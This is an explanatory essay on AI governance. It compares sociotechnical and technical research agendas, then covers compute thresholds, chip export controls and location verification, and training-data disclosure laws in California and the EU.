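# Sociotechnical and technical approaches to AI governance

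## What are the two approaches, and where did they come from?

AI governance covers the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes laws, regulators, company policies, technical standards and voluntary commitments. In the research field called technical AI governance, computer scientists and engineers develop ways to measure what an AI system can do, check a company's claims about it, or protect it from theft. Other researchers take a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as a single system, and look for the causes of success and harm throughout that system.

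Feng, Pang and colleagues contrasted the two approaches in *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, their proposal for a one-day workshop at the 2025 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction (HCI). They wrote that technical researchers had already proposed agendas for governing "data, models, and compute", the last meaning the computing power used to train and run AI. Concrete research directions were "only beginning to emerge" for the social infrastructure around those components, which includes the institutions, workplaces, labour, norms, expertise and means of redress on which a technology's results depend. They called the technical work valuable but "by no means sufficient on its own".

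The organisers wanted the workshop to start filling the gap, and gave it four tasks: anticipate which risks governance should address first, identify where to act and who should lead, design measures people can use in practice, and evaluate whether those measures work in context. Participants would draft a research agenda together. Afterwards, the organisers would release a public repository of goals, questions and resources, and perhaps a report.

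The agenda does not seem to have appeared. The list of papers on co-organiser Rock Yuren Pang's professional web page, *About Me*, runs to March 2026 and includes the workshop proposal but no agenda or report. This is weak evidence, since a list of papers might not include a shared repository.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, had already offered fifteen proposals, so the organisers' claim that concrete agendas had "yet to emerge" was too strong. Most of the proposals grew out of talks at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Seven concern governance, including research on liability law, on support for whistleblowers in AI companies, and on which forms of public deliberation lead to robust agreement. But each proposal only sketches a direction in a few paragraphs, while the main technical agenda lists twenty-five example research questions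 on the assessment of data, compute and models alone. A late start may not be the only reason for this imbalance. Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas that involved no novel research, such as creating new public institutions and changing corporate structures. Social infrastructure needs a lot of this kind of work, which fits badly into a list of open research problems.

### How data, compute, models and deployment fit together

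Suppose a company trains a language model, and a city's benefits office uses it to answer claimants' questions. The company starts with data, mostly text, and now commonly tens of terabytes of it. The model begins as a large set of numbers with no useful pattern, arranged in a fixed mathematical structure. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training takes so much compute because the program repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

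Training produces the model, which consists of the trained numbers and the software that runs them. The company then usually trains the model further on smaller datasets, some of which record which of two answers people preferred. These smaller datasets strongly influence how well the finished model suits its users.

Deployment begins when somebody puts the model to use. The benefits office connects it to a website, writes instructions for it, and decides whether to give it access to case files and whether staff check its answers. Here the company is the developer and the office is the deployer. Each answer the model produces also takes a little compute.

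Suppose the system wrongly tells a claimant that she does not qualify. An engineer can check whether the training data contained out-of-date rules, whether the model is weak in her language, and whether the office's instructions were poor. But the claimant may also lose her money because the office cut the caseworkers who used to catch such mistakes, or because she has no practical way to appeal. A researcher who takes the sociotechnical approach counts these as causes just as much as faulty data.

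### The technical agenda

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; reviewed version 2025) gives the fullest account of the technical approach. It defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", where "technical" covers work in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. Most AI safety researchers try to make systems behave better, while technical AI governance provides tools that help the people who govern those systems find out what they do and hold their makers to rules.

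Reuel and colleagues describe three ways such work helps. It can identify a need for action, as when someone who follows progress in video generation can predict the risk of deepfakes more accurately. It can inform a choice between instruments, such as a duty to register a system and a duty to disclose facts about it, because which one works may depend on technical details. It can also enhance the options by making an otherwise unenforceable rule enforceable. For example, if auditors could test a model reliably without seeing its inner workings, more outsiders could audit it.

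Watermarks illustrate why Reuel and colleagues think technical AI governance is necessary. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a detector program can find. The European Union, the White House, the G7 and the British government all took up the idea in policy documents. But Reuel and colleagues point out that it remained unclear whether the available methods could do what the policymakers wanted, or would keep working as AI improved.

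They arrange the open problems on a grid. Along one side are four targets, the parts of an AI system that a government or company might try to govern:

- data, meaning the collections used to train, adjust and test a system, and those it consults while running;
- compute, the hardware and processing resources needed to develop and deploy it;
- models and algorithms, including the learned numbers and the software for training and running them;
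- deployment, the use of the system in the real world, with its outputs, actions and impacts.

Along the other side are six capacities, the things a governing body or an outside researcher needs to be able to do.

| Capacity | What it allows | An example from the catalogue | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating a system's abilities, risks and wider effects | Measuring the downstream impact of a system in use | Deployment |
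| Access | Studying systems and data without unacceptable costs to privacy | Letting outsiders examine a dataset while protecting private information in it | Data |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was built or behaves | Confirming where a chip is | Compute |
| Security | Protecting components from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Preventing the theft of a model | Models and algorithms |
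| Operationalisation | Turning principles and legal duties into technical procedures | Translating a policy goal into a requirement that a developer can meet | All four |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development and its effects change | Mapping the supply chain behind AI systems | All four |

The six capacities are not presented as a complete list, and they overlap. For example, an auditor usually needs access to a model to verify a claim about it. Some capacities also conflict, since giving more outsiders broad access to a model creates more ways it might leak.

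The workshop organisers' phrase "data, models, and compute" leaves out the fourth target, deployment. Feng and colleagues do include "deployment infrastructure" in the body of their proposal, but this is narrower than what Reuel and colleagues mean by deployment, which includes how users interact with a system and how that affects the world. The difference affects where one draws the line between the two approaches, because the broader meaning brings some issues that arise after a model's release into technical governance. The catalogue has entries on downstream impact, access to the logs of users' conversations, and audits whose results others can verify.

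A better way to separate the two approaches is to follow a choice Reuel and colleagues make when they set out their four targets. They leave out organisational processes during development and deployment because the difficulties there are mostly not technical, though they recognise that these processes shape all four targets and that regulators could treat them as a target in their own right. At the benefits office, their agenda would therefore include a method for counting wrong answers in the conversation logs, but not the questions of who reads the count and whether that person has the authority to switch the system off.

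They call many of the tools in their catalogue "hypothetical and speculative" and do not promise that anyone can build them. Some could do harm. For example, hardware that lets a government see who is training very large models could also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. They warn against techno-solutionism, meaning reliance only on technical fixes for complex social problems that are often about values, and name a lack of democratic oversight as one of its dangers. They write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and they expect the main remedy for some problems, such as affected countries having no voice in international decisions about AI, to be non-technical. They describe sociotechnical approaches as potentially complementary to their own.

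The two groups are closer than the workshop's framing suggests. Feng and colleagues even take their definition of AI governance word for word from the technical catalogue. Researchers have since added some of the social topics to general research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists downstream impact assessment among its priorities and has a chapter on societal resilience, with sections on responding to incidents and on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

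### From the coal face to the computer

The word "sociotechnical" is much older than AI policy. It comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research and consulting body that British social scientists founded after working for the military in the Second World War. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published the institute's best-known early study, on the mechanisation of coal mining.

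In their May 2024 explainer *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf retell the story for policymakers. A mine had brought in large coal-cutting machines that should have greatly increased each worker's output, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down, and the gains disappeared. The Tavistock researchers watched and interviewed them. The miners had previously worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own short tunnel. The mine paid each team by the weight of its coal, so its members saw the result of their effort at once, took pride in it and competed with neighbouring teams. Because the new machines needed many men, they broke up the teams, made some of the old skills useless and replaced each team's tally with a total in which no one could find his share. The researchers concluded that the mine could recover its efficiency only if its managers understood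 machinery and social organisation as one unit, a "socio-technical system".

The retellings differ slightly. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) describes strikes and absenteeism despite obviously improved working conditions, whereas Chen and Metcalf stress what the miners had lost. Chen and Metcalf base their history on an account that Trist himself wrote in 1981, thirty years after the study. Both versions share the central observation that a machine's output depended on how people organised work around it. A regulator can learn from one case in one industry that this happens, but not how often it happens or how large the effect will be for another machine.

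Trist called the remedy "joint optimization", a phrase that *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) takes from his 1981 account. It means that a workplace performs well when its designers fit the technical and social parts to each other, instead of perfecting the machine and leaving the workers to adapt. The Tavistock researchers were giving practical advice to a paying client, and nobody had asked them whether the mine should have the machines at all or who should decide that.

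A later group of scholars, in science and technology studies, introduced those questions. Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch engineer and sociologist, worked with others on how social forces shape technologies. In his history of the bicycle, he asked why some early designs survived and others died out, and he found part of the answer in arguments about whether and how women should ride. Chen and Metcalf point out that writers in management tend to keep the hyphen in "socio-technical" while those in science and technology studies drop it. Managers in the first tradition want the system to work, but scholars in the second also want to know for whom it works and who had a say in its design. Writers on AI policy draw on both traditions, often without separating them.

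HCI researchers also took up the idea. In 2000 Mark Ackerman, who studied how groups work together through computers, applied it to software. He described a gap between what people require socially and what designers can build. People make subtle choices about what to share and with whom. An employee may tell one colleague about an illness, keep it from her manager, and change her mind a week later. A program needs such choices as explicit settings, and no list of settings captures what she does without thinking. Ackerman did not expect the gap to close, though he thought designers could understand it better and work around it.

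Ackerman's point is less hopeful than Trist's. Joint optimisation implies that a good enough designer can make the social and technical sides fit, while Ackerman thinks some social requirements will always be missing from the technical specification. Feng and colleagues cite him as one of their forerunners. The gap he described also affects the capacity that Reuel and colleagues call operationalisation, the translation of legal and ethical goals into technical procedures. For example, a program can easily find an exact copy of a protected text in a dataset, but whether the copy infringes copyright depends on legal judgements about similarity and intended use, which are much harder to write down as a test. Curtis and colleagues make the same observation about fairness, and conclude that societies need institutions, rather than a formula, to settle disputes about what an AI system should aim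 for.

### The word enters AI policy

Official documents quickly took up the term "sociotechnical" in 2023 and 2024, and Chen and Metcalf collect examples. In its January 2023 framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature". A year later the British government wrote of the "sociotechnical infrastructure" it would need to understand advanced AI. In the journal *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson went further and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers.

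The word "sociotechnical" has spread more evenly than the idea behind it. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, two committees of the European Parliament proposed that standards for AI should also consider risks to fundamental rights, the environment and society, as well as "sociotechnical aspects of the AI system". The proposal failed, and the final law refers to technical standards.

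American states show something similar. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The researchers coded all 18 for benefits and risks, and compared the risks with a catalogue that other researchers had compiled from the academic literature. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and tended to treat each risk in isolation and say little about the social setting that produces it. These findings call for some caution because Katharina Reinecke, one of the workshop's organisers, co-wrote the paper. The comparison also measures how far policymakers are from academics rather than from the truth, and the paper acknowledges that neither group has an ideal view.

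In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue from two case studies that sociotechnical research enters policy through lasting relationships between researchers and officials. They doubt that explaining the research better would be enough, and argue that the usual advice to "translate" findings overlooks how policy gets made.

The term "sociotechnical" is vague, and Chen and Metcalf think it may be among the most misunderstood in AI policy. They note that some official documents never define it, and they suspect some engineers use it to dismiss social problems as someone else's job. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on the evaluation of generative AI, also describes the word as fashionable and often diluted. Mehrotra and colleagues began a systematic review of how the word is used. In October 2024 they searched three academic databases and retrieved 1,525 articles,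 and from their early reading they distinguish three uses. Some authors add the word to a technical product to make it look legitimate or to satisfy a regulation. Others try to change how people build and deploy AI, for example by involving the affected communities in design. A third group uses it to criticise the economic and political arrangements behind the technology, including its labour conditions and its use of natural resources. The review was still under way when they reported, and they gave no count for each use, so it is too early to say how much of the literature uses the word without substance.

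Chen and Metcalf offer the most usable definition of "sociotechnical". They treat a sociotechnical perspective as an empirical method for observing how a technology operates in its setting, and they reject the term's use as a synonym for "ethical" or "good". They want policymakers to ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can actually solve and who holds power over whom. If the setting is part of the system, a developer cannot say that its duties ended at release. In the benefits office case, the company, the office and the regulator would all have to answer for what happened to the claimant.

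Sociotechnical writers disagree about how much damage a purely technical focus does. Chen and Metcalf accept that correcting training data, documenting the engineering and hunting for vulnerabilities are all necessary, and they call sociotechnical analysis a complement to this work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is much harsher. It argues that current AI risk management will multiply procedures that suit large technology companies and the mostly technical experts they employ, without reducing harm enough. If Chen and Metcalf are right, a regulator can adopt the technical tools now and add sociotechnical analysis later. If the harsher view is right, the companies and their experts will by then have settled which harms count and who is qualified to measure them.

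## What can be governed through computing power?

Few organisations can afford the computing power that a leading AI model needs, and governments have tried to use this in two ways. The European Union, California and New York use training compute to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the compute that developers there can train with. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes four properties that make compute attractive to regulators.

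Compute is detectable because large-scale training often requires thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that their makers can refuse to sell. Restricting access to a trained model is much harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models (the trained numbers, which anyone may download) at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Compute is also quantifiable, since engineers can count chips and operations, whereas they have no agreed unit for dataset quality.

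The last property is a concentrated supply chain, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging technology that frontier AI chips depend on. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these few companies therefore has some influence over nearly every advanced AI chip in the world.

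Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for very large data centres. Epoch located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Ownership was easier to trace, with 15.7 million chips matched to a company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellite images reliably show sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if dangerous models come to need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of an international agreement to fail.

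Sastry and colleagues think regulators can use the four properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards particular uses, and to enforce rules. Their examples include an international register of chips, subsidised compute for beneficial research, and hardware that blocks a risky training run until several parties approve it. They did not agree on which of these ideas, if any, were desirable. They also warn that controls on compute could, among other problems, leak commercial secrets, concentrate power, or miss specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases them towards finding compute important.

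### How to count training compute

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s, or operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed and measures how fast a chip computes.

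For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

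Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses only part of its network for each token, so the relevant number is its 37 billion active parameters. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10²⁵ (EU) | Compared with 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
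|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 times the threshold | 38% of the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% of the threshold | 3.3% of the threshold |

Both models date from 2024 and are now far from the frontier, but they show the method well because their developers published the inputs. Many companies no longer publish them. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) attributes this to competition and notes that the figures for many leading models are outsiders' estimates.

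An official can estimate a training run's compute from the hardware. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for an H100, one chip would need about 790 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days. Heim assumes a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which he calls optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $12.5 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP ten times as much, excluding staff and preliminary experiments. Most universities and small companies fall below a threshold at this level.

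The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then takes on additional duties. The total includes the main training run, later rounds of training, and the compute the developer uses to generate synthetic data (training material written by other models). It does not include the compute people use to run the finished model. The European Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators, but the Act has no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

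American thresholds have been less settled. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, whose final version combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. California later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York adopted it in the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would therefore exceed the European threshold but not California's or New York's.

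### A measure of risk, or a first filter?

Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues against governing AI through compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let smaller models do what only larger ones could do before. Llama-3 8B, for example, performed much better than Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

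Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If they can't predict this, nobody has good grounds for choosing 10²⁵ over a number ten times higher or lower, and she found no justification for the thresholds in the policies that use them. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but researchers observed this in models far below the thresholds. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold. She concluded that governments were basing regulation on a belief about future dangers, and asked them to specify those dangers.

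Her comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they look because they compare only parameters, one of the two quantities in the formula. A small model trained on a very large amount of text may have used as much compute as a bigger one trained on less. The examples show convincingly that size is a poor guide to ability, but we can infer less from them about total training compute.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of Hooker's premise but think it matters less than she does. Shortly before Hooker's paper, Lennart Heim described a threshold as a trigger for further evaluation, leaving the decision about a model's risk to later, closer tests. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want a mechanism for updating it. They agree that compute does not track every risk or show precisely how harmful a model may be. Its advantage is that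 a developer knows the amount before training starts, when there is still time to protect the model against theft or plan the tests. Test scores come later and are easier for a developer to manipulate. These replies are not fully independent, since Heim co-wrote both the article with Pistillo and the paper with Sastry.

A compute threshold can be used much as doctors use a cheap screening test before an expensive and more accurate one. A screening test can rank patients badly and still be useful, provided it rarely misses someone who is ill. If that is the right standard, it matters little that one model above the threshold is more dangerous than another with twice the compute. Hooker's objection is serious if dangerous models start to appear below the threshold.

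Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year, set at a percentile of the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile keeps up with the technology, but a developer planning a training run cannot know where its model will rank among models that others have not released yet, so the rule would lose some of the advance warning that Heim values. It would also select the same share of models every year, regardless of how dangerous they were.

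None of these proposals would have helped the claimant at the benefits office, because a model's training compute does not affect whether the office keeps its caseworkers. Heim limits thresholds to the most capable models and serious risks to society as a whole, and says that many of AI's other effects require rules on how it is used.

### What reasoning models did to the filter

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99% of the model's training compute. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind examined how this affects compute thresholds.

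The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The essay's guess is that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not published the figures, and o1 also spends longer on each answer, so the whole gain cannot be credited to training. Still, a rule that adds up FLOP counts pre-training and reasoning training equally, even though reasoning training apparently improved ability far more per FLOP.

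Reasoning training counts towards the total. By the essay's estimate, it was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, and at that pace it would soon have made up a large part of the total. Inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers, is harder for the filter to handle because the total excludes it. A model can do better with no further training if it reasons for longer, tries a problem many times, or uses tools such as web search and a coding environment. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found nothing about inference in any of them.

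Ordinary technical progress also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high one. The range is so wide that legislators can hardly predict how long a threshold will remain useful.

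Compute thresholds have become a less reliable filter, mainly for models that fall below them. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most training compute, which a threshold would still catch. This forecast comes partly from employees of a company that trains such models and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well thresholds work. Below the threshold, regulators could treat a low compute total as fair evidence of limited ability in 2023, but as of late 2026 they no longer can. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds remain useful for a first selection but cannot govern what happens after training.

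A government could try to regulate inference directly, but the four properties help much less there. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips for training, while a few are enough to run it. Very heavy use would still need a large cluster, which officials could find. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and concluded that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but that none is adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second assessor checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

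### Who checks the count?

A threshold works only if officials know how much compute a developer has used. Officials in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no independent technical system for checking those figures in any of the three. He then assessed twenty mechanisms that work through chips and data centres, and their readiness varies widely.

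Cloud companies' billing records can be used now, because a company that rents out chips already knows how many a customer used, for how long and how the customer connected them. Each company's records cover only the chips it rents out, so they miss chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. Programs can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests they were right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, though nobody had systematically tested them against a customer who disguised the work. Electricity meters give a cruder signal, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run.

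The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations as they happen. One design would add thousands of small security blocks to an H100 and use less than 1% of its area. Chips already contain counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. The studies that Ansari reviewed report no working prototype of a secure meter. One estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and that it would need four more years to spread widely enough to be useful, a total of five and a half to eight years. If the pessimistic estimates of technical progress are right, the thresholds of 2026 will mean little by then.

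### Export controls and the location of chips

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls define restricted chips by their performance, so officials don't need to count anyone's training runs. Exporters need a license, and officials can refuse applications or decide them case by case. Related controls cover chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for a restricted country to make replacements for the chips it cannot buy. The policy depends directly on the excludability of chips and on their concentrated supply chain.

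Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that in early December 2026 the US government was still allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, case by case. Congress was preparing stricter rules for Blackwell, the generation after the H200. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress new powers over exports of advanced chips, require companies to track their chips, and put pressure on allied countries to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told them that it would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The licences matter because a customer can rent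 a chip over the internet without importing it.

The bill was not yet law, though the House could vote on it within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the text as negotiated language, which usually means leaders of both chambers have settled most of their differences. However, The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), reported that Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill the previous year.

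Once a chip has left the country, enforcing export controls depends on knowing where it went. A licence records what the buyer promised, but it doesn't show officials whether the buyer later resold the chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown. Criminal cases give an idea of the scale. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), citing NBC News. That figure is an allegation from one case and measures dollar value, not the number of chips. It covers only what investigators noticed, so it is not a national total.

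Location verification would let officials check where a chip is after its sale. In the version that CSET considers most robust, a landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Because real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, the chip is usually much nearer than this limit. Using several landmarks can narrow the area.

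The method is conclusive only when a chip replies quickly. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in another country or that the network was busy, and no reply may mean that someone has unplugged the chip. CSET therefore expects the method to produce leads for investigators and to raise smugglers' costs. It judges the cost of the method feasible but "non-trivial", and thinks policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings.

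People disagree about whether the tracking technology is ready, and most of those commenting have money at stake. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed a different account from Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the tracking bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' requests for confirmation. Three companies that develop location technology have written to Congress in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it.

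In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examines the version of the tracking bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department can choose among several kinds, including software, hardware, and periodic visits to the place where the chip should be. Rehman argues that these visits need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who can predict them can move the chips back beforehand. The text negotiated in December may differ from the committee's version.

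Even a very good signal leaves a lot of work for people. Somebody has to record where each chip ought to be and update the record when the chip changes hands. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for this, whether BIS, the chip designers or an outside organisation, because in a chain of owners each could leave the job to the next. It recommends that an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the servers to avoid a conflict of interest. Inspectors must then follow up the leads. If the rule covered a million chips and one in a thousand failed to respond properly each month, mostly for innocent reasons, investigators would have a thousand cases a month to sort through, many in countries where American officials need the host government's permission to enter a building.

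A tracking law could therefore produce plenty of accurate data and still catch few smugglers, if Congress pays for the signals but not the investigators. The Commerce Department could also choose a much cheaper option, since the bill as drafted would accept a company's own statement of where its chips are, according to Newsroom America. Officials would have to take the company's word, as they already do with the compute figures that developers report.

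## What can be governed through training data?

A reliable count of training compute would show how large a training run was, but not what data the model learned from. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a fairly small model can match a larger one in a narrow field if its developer trains it on sufficiently specific data. Such a model could stay far below any compute threshold. This is one reason some researchers want governments to control training data as well, and why *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) proposes basing rules on both data and models.

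Data is much harder to control than chips. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, describe it as non-rival, often non-excludable, easy to replicate and increasingly easy to synthesise. Non-rival means that one developer's use of a text doesn't leave less of it for others. Unlike a chip smuggler, someone who sells a dataset can keep the original and sell it again. Owners can still exclude some users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists contract terms that forbid training as one instrument of governance, and a publisher can put its archive behind a paywall, but neither step removes copies already in circulation.

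Synthetic data weakens control further. If a publisher refuses to license its medical textbooks, a developer can ask an existing model to write thousands of pages on the same subjects. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that synthetic data could undermine compute governance as well as data governance.

Hausenloy and colleagues therefore look for control points along the supply chain, among the people who produce, collect, sell and train on data. They survey fifteen mechanisms and recommend five that they think others have neglected:

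- Producers would plant canary tokens, unique strings that show up later if a model has trained on the text.
- Developers would use automated filters to remove malicious content before and after the main training run.
- Developers and data vendors would have to report on their datasets.
- Companies would protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, against theft.
- Vendors would check who their customers are, as banks do.

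The last proposal could work for specialised data that only a few companies sell, but it would do little about text that anyone can copy from the web.

### What developers have disclosed

California and the European Union began by requiring disclosure. Under California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer that offers generative AI to Californians must post documentation about its training data, including "a high-level summary of the datasets". The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the requirement covers systems released since 2022.

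*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill's disclosure requirements became less detailed as it moved through the legislature. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility, legislators replaced the requirement for "a description" of the datasets with one for a high-level summary and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. The final law has no enforcement provisions.

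The largest developers responded with documents of very different quality. OpenAI's is short and names broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and information from users. Google covers its AI services from Search to YouTube in one brief statement, but admits that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

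Elon Musk's xAI sued instead, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI took its case to an appeals court on 18 November, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no published decision ten days later. The trade-secret argument looks weak, given that OpenAI and Google posted only a few general sentences. Popular AI notes that an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model was trained on her drawings may learn the name of a source and a collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

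The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives European developers a form with sections on public and private datasets, websites the developer crawled, users' data, synthetic data, and the removal of illegal content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the form into a checklist of 242 items. When they looked for summaries in January 2026, they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

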